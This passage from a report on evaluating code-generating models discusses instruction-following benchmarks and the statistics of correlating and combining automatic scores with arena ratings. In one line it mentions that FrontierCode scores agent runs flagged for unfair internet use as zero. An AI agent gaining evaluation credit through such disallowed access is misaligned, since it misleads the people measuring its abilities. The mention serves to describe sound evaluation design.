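| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 5.0% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 7.9% | 20.8% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4% | 21.3% | 10.1% | 19.8% |

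Task-level scores are low mostly because small failure rates on each instruction compound. With five instructions in one prompt, Claude 4 Opus obeys 85.6% of them. If its failures were independent of each other, it would obey all five 46% of the time (0.856⁵), which is almost exactly its actual rate. Its success rate per instruction falls only a little, from 88.8% with one instruction to 85.6% with five, so the models seem slightly unreliable on each instruction rather than overwhelmed by having five.

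Adding instructions usually lowered the pass rate. With five instructions in a single prompt, it fell by an average of 5.9% on Big-SWE-IF and 6.6% on Live-SWE-IF. The full results include exceptions, although Zhong and colleagues write that the pass rate fell for every model. Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more Big-SWE-IF problems with five instructions than with none, and GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose from 22.3% to about 25.1% on Live-SWE-IF.

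The tests may cause some of the regression. One instruction requires models to handle files with `pathlib` instead of Python's `open()` function. Some tests replace `open()` with a stand-in that supplies fake file contents. Code that follows the instruction bypasses the stand-in, looks for a real file and crashes. Zhong and colleagues mention this risk in their notes on the instruction. This problem can't explain much of the average regression, because so few of the instructions concern libraries.

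Models generally followed more instructions but broke more code when they edited step by step. Their task-level instruction-following scores were higher by an average of 3 to 4.5 percentage points on Big-SWE-IF and around 8 on Live-SWE-IF. With five instructions, their average functional regression was about 9.5% on Big-SWE-IF and 9.9% on Live-SWE-IF. But nine of the 24 models on Live-SWE-IF, including Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, preserved function better when they edited step by step.

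The order of the instructions also mattered. Models tended to follow the first instruction best when working from a single prompt, and the last one best when editing code over several rounds. After five rounds of editing on Big-SWE-IF, Claude 3.5 Haiku's code met the last instruction 73% of the time and the first only 61%, perhaps because later edits undid earlier ones.

Models with similar overall IF scores can also differ widely by category. Among seven leading models on Big-SWE-IF, GPT-5 was the best at logic instructions (93.6%) and the worst at style (73.6%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at style (90.3%) and the worst at documentation (52.3%). GPT-5 was slightly ahead overall, but Gemini would have overtaken it if the benchmark had included enough extra style instructions.

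### Newer scores on bigger tasks

Later benchmarks show a similar gap between obeying most rules and obeying all of them. In *CIFE*, Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025) gave models 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each. Strong models satisfied over 90% of the constraints, but satisfied every constraint on only 39% to 66% of the tasks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer met the constraints, which covered matters such as security. A language model can check a wider range of constraints than a linter can, but the results depend on its accuracy as a judge.

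*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and change a whole project. Its 217 tasks have an average of 33 checks each, and the rules come from several places, including the user's request and the project's own files. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 86% of the checks but completed 28% of the tasks without breaking a rule. If errors were independent, multiplying the pass rates for 33 checks would give a completion rate below 1%, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

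In the most recent study, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guides of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified into 823 rules that software can check. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then worked on all 500 problems in two agent programs. They solved 75% to 94% of the problems but obeyed only 52% to 64% of the rules that applied.

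One reason is that the agents seldom read the rules. Truong and colleagues told them where to find the guides, but on average only 29% of runs tried to open one. When the researchers put all the rules in a single file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by about nine percentage points, and the best result was 71%. Pass rates barely changed, whereas added instructions usually lowered them in the 2025 experiments. The two compliance figures aren't directly comparable. SWE-IF puts five instructions in the prompt, while these agents faced an average of 23 applicable rules per run. In addition, half of their violations on solved problems concerned how they worked, such as failing to run the tests before saving a change.

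### What the verifiers leave out

A verifier can check that a function has a description in the right format, but not that the description is true. A description of `fib(n)` as returning prime numbers would still pass. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed checks can't measure how well a program's interfaces are designed, how easy its code is to maintain, or how elegant an algorithm is, and they suggest using language models to judge these qualities. They also note that linters occasionally flag good code or miss a violation.

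The tests by Zhong and colleagues cover only Python. The same method should work for other languages, since JavaScript and Java also have linters, but a model's behavior in Python may not predict its behavior in other languages. The tasks are also small, usually a single function or short program. Zhong and colleagues defend this choice by saying that most LMArena coding conversations also involve snippets or single files. That is a good reason to use small tasks to predict LMArena ratings, but a weaker reason to use the result to choose an agent for a large project.

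*SWE-NFI* (2026) applies similar checks to larger codebases, using changes that developers had made to real projects. Its 92 rules cover documentation, error handling, libraries, style and logic, nearly the same five categories as VeriCode. But the rules that matter in a project are often specific to it. Truong and colleagues found that only 12 of their 823 rules had a close match in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one. A model could therefore follow every general Python convention and still break the rules of the project it was working on.

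## Measuring how well two rankings agree

The composite that correlates best with arena ratings may change with the correlation formula or the set of models. Researchers mostly use the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation coefficients. The example below illustrates them with five of the 30 rated models in the data from Zhong and colleagues. The automatic scores come from Big-SWE-IF, with one added instruction for IF, and ranks are in parentheses.

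| Model | Arena rating | Func | IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1481 (1) | 51.05 (1) | 88.77 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 1467 (2) | 46.49 (4) | 82.89 (2) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1431 (3) | 50.18 (2) | 67.89 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 1352 (4) | 49.82 (3) | 77.46 (3) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1332 (5) | 40.00 (5) | 65.96 (5) |

Five models keep the arithmetic short, but they are a poor guide to the other 25.

### Three coefficients

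Pearson's r uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In this formula, x is a model's arena rating, y is its automatic score, a bar marks an average, and Σ means adding up over all the models. A model raises the top of the fraction if it is above average on both scales or below average on both. Claude 4 Opus is 68.4 points above the average rating and 12.2 above the average IF, which adds 833. DeepSeek V3 is 18.4 points above the average rating but 8.7 below the average IF, which subtracts 160. The five models' contributions add up to 1,820. The bottom, 2,617, is the largest total that scores with this much spread could produce, so r is 1,820 divided by 2,617, or 0.70. The same calculation for Func gives 0.57.

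Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. IF puts DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o one place out each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Func puts GPT-5 two places out and the same two models one place out each. Σd² is then 6, and ρ is 0.7.

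Kendall's τ (tau) counts pairs of models:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that both scales put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs. IF reverses only DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Func puts GPT-5 below both of those models, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Without ties, a Kendall's τ of 0.8 means the score orders 90% of pairs correctly, and 0.6 means 80%.

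IF does better on all three coefficients for these models, but the coefficients are not on a common scale. The same IF ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and a Kendall correlation of 0.8. For large samples that follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a Spearman of about 0.68 and a Kendall of only about 0.49.

### When the coefficients disagree

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Pass rates can't exceed 100%, while arena ratings have no upper limit, so the relation between them may be curved. Suppose five models with ratings of 1100, 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500 have pass rates of 20, 60, 80, 90 and 95%. Both measures put the models in the same order, so both rank coefficients are 1. Pearson's is 0.93, because each extra 100 rating points brings a smaller gain in pass rate than the last.

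Ignoring the size of the gaps also loses information. IF reverses only one pair, but the mistake is serious. Voters put DeepSeek V3 above GPT-4o by 79 points, enough to win about 61% of votes, while IF puts it almost ten percentage points below. Pearson's coefficient accounts for the size of these gaps, which is largely why it is 0.70 for IF, while Spearman's is 0.9. Kendall's coefficient would have dropped by the same amount if IF had instead reversed a near-tie, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

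The main annual machine translation competition, held at the Conference on Machine Translation, used Spearman's coefficient to compare automatic scores with human judgments until 2014, when it switched to Pearson's. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) explains that it switched because many translation systems had nearly equal scores, and Spearman's coefficient harshly penalized any automatic score that ordered them differently from the human judges.

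Even two good rankings will often disagree on the order of models that are nearly equal. Suppose two benchmarks each have a 75% chance of ordering a pair of models correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on that pair only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so the pair contributes an average of 0.25 to Kendall's coefficient, compared with 1 if they always agreed. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, gives a general formula for this. As two benchmarks grow, their disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that eventually depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

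Exact ties need a small correction. Four pairs of the 30 models have identical style-controlled ratings, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite at 1352. For Spearman's coefficient, tied models share the average of their ranks, and the full formula replaces the shortcut. For Kendall's, the usual remedy is a version called τ-b:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(P − Tx)(P − Ty)]

P is the number of pairs, and Tx and Ty are the numbers of pairs tied on each scale. With four ties among 435 pairs, the correction hardly matters. It would matter a lot if a researcher treated any two models whose rank spreads overlap as tied, as Arena does.

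### What one weak model can do

Dropping Gemma 3 12B from the example changes the three coefficients by very different amounts:

| Coefficient | IF, five models | IF, without Gemma | Func, five models | Func, without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Spearman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Func's Pearson correlation came entirely from one model with both a low pass rate and a low rating. Among the other four, a higher pass rate goes with a slightly lower rating. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B, whose pass rates are well below the rest, can have a similar effect on the correlation across the full set of 30 models.

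Mathur and colleagues found this problem throughout the results of the 2019 translation competition. Human judges had rated the output of each translation system on a scale from 0 to 100, and dozens of automatic metrics had scored the same systems. The best known, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. These are some of the Pearson correlations between metrics and human ratings, with and without outlying systems:

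| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers | Systems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 2 of 22 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 2 of 22 |
| English to German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 2 of 22 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 | 2 of 11 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 | 1 of 12 |
| Gujarati to English | ESIM | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 of 11 |

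With two outliers included, YiSi-2 looked like an excellent metric for English to German, but it was useless for telling the other 20 systems apart. The outliers also hid the differences between metrics, as BLEU trailed ESIM by 0.02 with them and by 0.12 without them. The last two rows show the opposite effect. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad English-to-Russian system, and this error produced a strong negative correlation.

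Mathur and colleagues identify outliers using the median instead of the average, because extreme values distort the average. They calculate the median human score and the scores' median distance from it, then multiply that distance by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They remove any system whose human score is more than 2.5 of these units from the median. They use only human scores for this step because an unusual automatic score may be evidence of the metric's errors.

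Because of that restriction, the rule can keep a model that voters rate near the median even if its automatic score makes it dominate the correlation. Gemma is an example. The median rating of the five models is 1431, and one unit is 74 points, so Gemma is only 1.3 units below the median and the rule keeps it. On Func, it is 5.4 units below.

Removing such models isn't always right either, because a developer with a wide range of models may want a score that separates weak ones from strong ones. But separating them is easy, and one coefficient can't show whether the score is also accurate on the hard comparisons. Mathur and colleagues recommend calculating the correlation both with and without outliers, and say that a plot of the two scores against each other is the best guide.

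### How uncertain a correlation is

A correlation from 30 models is an estimate of what a researcher would find with many more models of the same kind. The usual approximate interval for Pearson's coefficient comes from a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The transformed value, z, has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.70, z is 0.867. With 30 models the standard error is 0.192, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.490 to 1.245. Transforming both ends back gives 0.45 to 0.85. The interval depends heavily on the number of models:

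| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

The first row is very rough, but real data can be just as unstable. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for groups of four neighboring German-to-English systems. BLEU agreed perfectly with the human ratings of the systems ranked second to fifth, but for the top four its correlation was −1.

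Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent draws, and they aren't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team made 18 of the 30. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they tend to produce similar output. For example, all six Claude models gain more than the average of 41 points when LMArena corrects for style, and all three rated Gemini models gain less. If a developer's style raises its models' ratings from voters but not their linter scores, the models will all deviate from the overall trend in the same direction, and adding another will provide little new evidence.

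For a correlation of 0.70, the interval is 0.45 to 0.85 if all 30 models are independent. But the models come from ten families. If the models in each family were exact copies, they would carry only as much information as ten models, and the interval would be 0.13 to 0.92. Models in the same family do differ, so the true interval lies between these two.

### Testing whether one score does better than another

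Two scores' correlations with arena ratings can have wide, overlapping intervals and still differ reliably. Both correlations use the same models and ratings, so an unusual sample tends to raise or lower them together. The relevant uncertainty is therefore in the difference between them.

The Williams test answers this for Pearson correlations. Call the correlations of two automatic scores with the human ratings r₁ and r₂, and the correlation between the two automatic scores r₁₂. The test calculates

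t = (r₁ − r₂) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. It then compares t with a standard table, using n − 3 degrees of freedom. With 30 models, a t above about 2.05 counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a composite correlates 0.75 with the ratings and IF alone correlates 0.70. If the composite and IF correlate 0.9 with each other, t is 0.88, and the lead of 0.05 could easily be chance. The composite would have to correlate about 0.81 with the ratings to pass the test. If the composite and IF instead correlate 0.99, the same lead gives a t of 3.1, which is clearly significant. Chance rarely makes two nearly identical scores differ that much in how well they correlate with the ratings.

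The translation competition has used this test to pick its winners, the metrics that no other metric significantly beats. Like Fisher's interval, the test assumes that the models are independent. It also assumes that both scores were fixed beforehand, so t will be too high if a researcher chose the composite's weight using the same 30 models.

The bootstrap is more flexible and works for any coefficient. It resamples whole models, rather than votes as for the arena ratings. Each model keeps its rating and both automatic scores, so every resample yields two correlations and the difference between them. If the middle 95% of several thousand differences excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to which models happened to be available. Resampling can repeat a model, which creates ties, so τ-b is the right version of Kendall's coefficient to use.

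Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used this method for a question similar to the one about composites. They used results from nine benchmarks of AI agents to rank 54 models in two ways. The first ranking used each model's plain average score, and the second used a statistical estimate of its skill that allowed for differences between the tasks and between the programs that ran the models. They compared both rankings with results on four outside benchmarks.

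The statistical estimate agreed better than the plain average with all four leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, where 20 models overlapped, its Kendall correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the plain average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.50. The other three comparisons had only six or seven models each, and their intervals also included zero. Removing any single model never reversed the result, so it doesn't depend on one outlier, but it could still be due to chance in the whole sample. A pooled analysis of 52 observations gave stronger support, with correlations of 0.63 for the statistical estimate and 0.43 for the plain average, though some of those observations are the same model on different leaderboards. A lead of 0.2 is large for this field, so smaller leads from 30 models deserve caution.

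A researcher can account for model families by resampling whole families instead of individual models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does the same with evaluation metrics, drawing each one with all its scenarios and the results for ten models, and it uses the same draws for both quantities in a comparison. With SWE-IF, each resample would consist of ten families, some of them repeated. The result would still be approximate because ten is a small number for a bootstrap, but it would reflect the uncertainty better than treating seven OpenAI models as independent evidence.

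### How the choice of models changes the answer

People who build a new benchmark often check it by correlating its scores with those of an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. They analyzed more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models to see how much the result depends on choices that researchers rarely justify.

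The Kendall correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a small set of conversation questions, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. For small sets of models, the standard deviation of the correlations approached 0.25. Models close in rank also produced lower correlations than the same number of randomly chosen models. Two benchmarks can therefore agree well across a broad range of models but poorly on the top five, which are usually the ones buyers care about.

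Agreement also depended on which established benchmark was used for comparison. AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that Perlitz and colleagues list as Alpaca v2, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both supposedly measure similar abilities.

The choice of coefficient also affected the measured agreement. Pearson correlations were typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data. On the fitted line, a Kendall correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.73, so a researcher who regards anything above 0.7 as good agreement would accept the Pearson figure but reject the Kendall figure. The 0.2 difference is an average and can't be used to convert individual results. In the five-model example, Pearson is lower than Kendall.

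Perlitz and colleagues recommend testing at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range, and reporting separate results for groups of close competitors. They also recommend using an average of several established benchmarks instead of one, and judging a correlation against those of other benchmarks instead of a fixed threshold. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. A study of human preference can follow only some of this advice. An average of several arenas might be more stable than one, but it would mix the preferences of people who vote on very different things.

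Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Strong models tend to do well at most things, so a correlation of 0.7 with arena ratings doesn't by itself show that a score measures what voters care about.

Fixed thresholds remain common. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) rate benchmarks partly by their average Kendall correlation with others in the same field, and call anything above 0.7 high and 0.4 to 0.7 moderate. IFBench, an instruction-following test, counts as high at 0.71, and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro counts as moderate at 0.65. But the study used only 11 models, which make 55 pairs, so reversing one pair changes a correlation by 0.036. The 0.06 gap between the two benchmarks is therefore equivalent to fewer than two reversed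 pairs per comparison. The models also come from four families and range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a spread that makes agreement easier to reach.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

With three coefficients, several possible sets of models and no agreed threshold, a researcher can usually find some combination that favors a new score. One protection is to decide what will count as agreement before seeing the results. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, did this for a benchmark that has nothing to do with code. It asks language models to forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centers, such as adding evening staff. Siddiqui and Perera wanted to know whether the models that forecast best in the simulation also forecast best for 33 real changes at call centers, software teams and other workplaces. On October 29, 2026, before running the benchmark, they set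 five criteria:

| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation across 12 models | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% bootstrap interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation after removing one source of real changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation after removing one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Test of whether the models differ at all on the real changes | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

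The comparison met all five criteria. It also met a sixth, which was added after the benchmark results were in and marked as late. For this criterion, the changes whose source a model had recognized were removed, and the correlation was still 0.83.

Siddiqui and Perera had an advance plan, but they fixed the final list of 33 changes only on November 2, when they already knew the benchmark results. A p-value threshold of 0.2 is also lenient. They calculated their interval, 0.50 to 0.92, by resampling the real changes while keeping the same 12 models and their benchmark ranks, so it covers uncertainty from the choice of changes but not from the choice of models. Fisher's formula covers uncertainty from the choice of models and gives roughly 0.73 to 0.98. An interval that allowed for both would be wider than either.

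They also checked whether simpler rankings did as well. The benchmark correctly ordered 89% of the pairs of models on the real changes, compared with 67% for a ranking by price and 60% for LMArena's text leaderboard. They label the LMArena comparison post hoc because their plan allowed it only if the leaderboard listed every model, and one was missing. To test a composite of Func and IF in the same way, a researcher would choose the models, the correlation coefficient and the smallest worthwhile improvement over the better single score before calculating any correlations.

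## Choosing the weights of a composite

The Pearson correlation between the composite α·IF + (1−α)·Func and the arena ratings depends on α and five other numbers. Two are the correlations of IF and Func with the ratings, rI and rF. The third is the correlation between IF and Func, c. The last two are the standard deviations of IF and Func across the models, sI and sF.

### When a mixture beats both of its parts

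A correlation is a covariance (the average product of two quantities' distances from their means) divided by both standard deviations. The covariance of IF with the ratings is therefore rI·sI·sR, where sR is the standard deviation of the ratings. Covariances add up in the same proportions as the scores, so the composite's covariance with the ratings is

sR·[α·sI·rI + (1−α)·sF·rF].

The composite's own variance is

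α²·sI² + (1−α)²·sF² + 2α(1−α)·c·sI·sF.

The last term is there because two scores that rise together make their sum vary more. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes sR:

r = [α·sI·rI + (1−α)·sF·rF] / √[α²·sI² + (1−α)²·sF² + 2α(1−α)·c·sI·sF]

In an invented example, IF correlates 0.70 with the ratings, Func correlates 0.55 with them, and the two scores correlate 0.5 with each other. The standard deviation is 8 points for IF and 4 for Func. At α = 0.5, the numerator is 3.9 and the denominator is √28, or about 5.29, so the composite correlates 0.74 with the ratings, slightly more than IF alone.

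If we rescale both scores to a standard deviation of 1 and add a small amount w of Func to IF, the numerator of the fraction grows from rI to rI + w·rF. The denominator grows from 1 to about 1 + w·c, which on its own would lower the correlation by about w·c·rI. Adding Func therefore helps only if rF is greater than c·rI. Likewise, adding a small amount of IF to Func helps only if rI is greater than c·rF. A mixture with positive weights can beat both scores only if both conditions hold. When both scores correlate positively with the ratings, the better one always meets its condition, so only the weaker one needs checking.

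In the example, Func's 0.55 is well above 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.35, so a mixture can gain. If the two scores correlated 0.8 with each other, Func would need more than 0.56 and would just miss. The table gives the composite's correlation with the ratings in both cases, after rescaling both scores to the same spread:

| Weight on IF | IF and Func correlate 0.5 | IF and Func correlate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
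| 0 (Func alone) | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.25 | 0.652 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.722 | 0.659 |
| 0.75 | 0.735 | 0.689 |
| 1 (IF alone) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the right-hand column, every bit of Func makes the composite worse, although Func is a fairly good predictor by itself. It mostly repeats what IF already measures, and the part it doesn't share with IF has slightly the wrong relation to the ratings. In the left-hand column, the best possible correlation is 0.737, from the formula

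r² = (rI² + rF² − 2c·rI·rF) / (1 − c²).

That is a gain of less than 0.04 over IF alone, even though the second score is useful and differs substantially from the first.

### Why a raw weight doesn't measure importance

With standard deviations of 8 for IF and 4 for Func, the best α in the first case is 0.52. If the standard deviations were 4 and 8 instead, and all three correlations stayed the same, the best α would be 0.81, even though IF and Func would predict the votes exactly as well as before. The best α therefore doesn't measure the importance that voters attach to instructions. Reading it that way would imply that they care almost equally about instructions and tests in one case, and four times as much about instructions in the other.

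A score's spread depends partly on its builders' choices, such as how hard to make the problems. Among the five real models in the earlier correlation examples, the standard deviation is 9.7 points for IF and 4.5 for Func. At α = 0.5, IF would contribute about two thirds of the weighted spread.

The usual remedy is to standardise each score before weighting it:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

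Standardised scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A raw weight α converts to a standardised weight of α·sI / [α·sI + (1−α)·sF]. After this conversion, both versions of the example give the same best weight for IF, 0.68. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls it "nonsensical" to weight scores on different scales equally without standardising them first.

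Index builders often use min-max scaling instead, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. This leaves the standard deviations unequal, and one very weak model can compress the differences among all the others. Standardising also has drawbacks, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings*. It works less well for very lopsided distributions, and editions of an index aren't directly comparable if the average and standard deviation have changed between them.

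Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so averages three scores. If the scores are unrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the average. The other two account for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these, but the three shares must add up to 1.)

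Standardising doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration correlate 0.7 with each other and neither correlates with publications, the average of all three shares 66% of its variance with each of those two and only 23% with publications. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) offers a correction that adjusts the weights using all the correlations between the scores. For the dean, it gives weights of 1 for publications and 0.59 for each of the others. Two standardised scores with equal weights always have equal influence, but the problem could affect averages of three or more benchmarks, such as the coding agent index from Artificial Analysis.

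Even the best standardised weight is a poor measure of what voters value, because it depends on how strongly the scores are correlated with each other. If the correlation between IF and Func rose from 0.5 to 0.7, Func's best weight would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, even if Func's correlation with the ratings stayed at 0.55.

### Equal weights and fitted weights

Equal weights need no human ratings, so they can't adapt to the accidents of a particular set of models. Dawes compared them with weights from regression, a method that finds the weights giving the most accurate predictions on the data at hand. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome:

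| Outcome | Data | Equal weights | Regression, same data | Regression, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 scores | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 scores | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Regression weights always predicted better than equal weights on the data used to fit them. On new data, they did better only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per score. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per score to beat equal weights. Thirty models and two scores give 15 cases per score, which is the bottom of that range, and effectively fewer if some models belong to the same family.

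Equal weights can do well because small changes to the best weights barely change the correlation, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". In the example where the composite does better than any single score, any weight on IF from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a correlation within 0.007 of the best. Estimating the weights therefore often improves the correlation only slightly.

Adding more scores also soon stops helping much. Dawes derives the correlation between an outcome and a composite of M equally weighted, standardised scores. It equals the sum of the scores' separate correlations with the outcome, divided by √[M + M(M−1)·c̄], where c̄ is their average correlation with each other. If two scores each correlate 0.5 with the ratings and 0.6 with each other, their composite correlates 0.56 with the ratings. A composite of ten such scores reaches 0.625, and adding more could not raise it above 0.65.

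Forecasters have found the same advantage for simple averages. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), equal weights are so often hard to beat that economists speak of the "forecast combination puzzle". The paper proves that equal weights are best under certain conditions, including that all the forecasts are equally good. Func and IF may not be equally good predictors. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) warns that the success of such simple rules doesn't show that they generally do better in new settings.

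Grid search calculates the correlation at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then keeps the weight with the highest correlation. Its main advantage is that a plot of all the results shows whether the peak is sharp or flat. The position of the peak depends on which correlation coefficient is used. On Big-SWE-IF, Zhong and colleagues found it at 0.4 for Pearson's and 0.7 for Spearman's.

Regression directly finds the weights that maximise Pearson correlation with the ratings. For standardised scores, they are in the ratio (rI − c·rF) to (rF − c·rI), the same quantities that determine whether combining the scores helps. Unlike a search from 0 to 1, regression can produce negative weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, it would give Func a weight of −0.03, so a model would lose points for passing tests. This composite may fit the ratings slightly better, but few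 people would accept it as a measure of good code.

Regression also shows how uncertain the weights are. In the invented example where the composite improves prediction, the fitted weights are 0.57 for IF and 0.27 for Func. With 30 independent models, the 95% interval for Func's weight runs from about −0.04 to 0.57. Because that interval includes zero, 30 models would be too few to establish that Func adds anything, even though it does in this example.

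Regularised regression reduces this uncertainty by penalising extreme weights. Ridge regression, the best-known form, penalises the sum of the squared weights. As the penalty grows, the ratio of the two weights approaches rI to rF, which here is 0.70 to 0.55, close to equal. The lasso, a related method, can drop scores by setting their weights to exactly zero. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a version that pulls the weights towards each other instead of towards zero. This is sensible for a composite because it keeps the weights equal unless the data give good reason to change them. The researcher must still choose the size of the penalty, usually by testing several on models left out of the fit.

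### Minimums and gates

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. At α = 0.5, a gain of one percentage point in instructions followed offsets a loss of one point in problems solved. People may not accept that trade, since neatly formatted code that doesn't work is of little use to most of them.

One alternative is to give each model the lower of its two scores. With raw percentages, this can ignore one score entirely. All five models in the earlier examples have a Func between 40 and 51 and an IF between 65 and 89, so the minimum would always be Func. If the scores are standardised first, the minimum is the score on which a model is weaker relative to the others.

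A gate is applied to each answer separately and gives no credit for following instructions unless the code passes its tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a similar rule, in which each solution gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, but the score drops to zero if the solution fails any criterion that a project's maintainer would reject the change over. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs flagged for unfair use of the internet also get zero.

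A gate can distinguish between models that have the same weighted sum. For example, two models might each solve 50 of 100 problems and follow the single added instruction on 80. The first model follows it in all 50 of its working answers, the second in only 30. Every weighted sum of Func and IF is the same for both models, but their gated scores, which count only working answers that follow the instruction, are 50 and 30. Calculating a gated score requires the results for each answer, not just each model's averages.

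### Why a Spearman curve moves in steps

Pearson's correlation changes smoothly with α, while Spearman's stays constant until two models swap places. A swap can happen only if one model leads on Func and the other on IF, and it happens where their composites are equal:

α = (gap in Func) / (gap in Func + gap in IF)

In the invented example from the start, model A trails B by 10 points on Func and leads it by 20 on IF, so A overtakes B at α = 1/3. Spearman's correlation for the original four models, A to D, and for all five after adding model E, changes as follows:

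| Range of α | Four models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.33 to 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.41 to 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.57 to 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the fifth model included, the peak narrows from a third of the whole range to the interval between 0.64 and 0.67. A grid search in steps of 0.1 would miss it, and no mixture would appear to do better than IF alone. A finer search would find the peak, but the mixture's whole advantage there comes from B and C changing places.

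With thirty models, the steps are smaller and more numerous. The highest step can still be narrow, and its position may depend on two models with nearly equal ratings. A peak at α = 0.7 is more convincing if the correlation is also high at 0.6 and 0.8.

### How a useless score can seem to help

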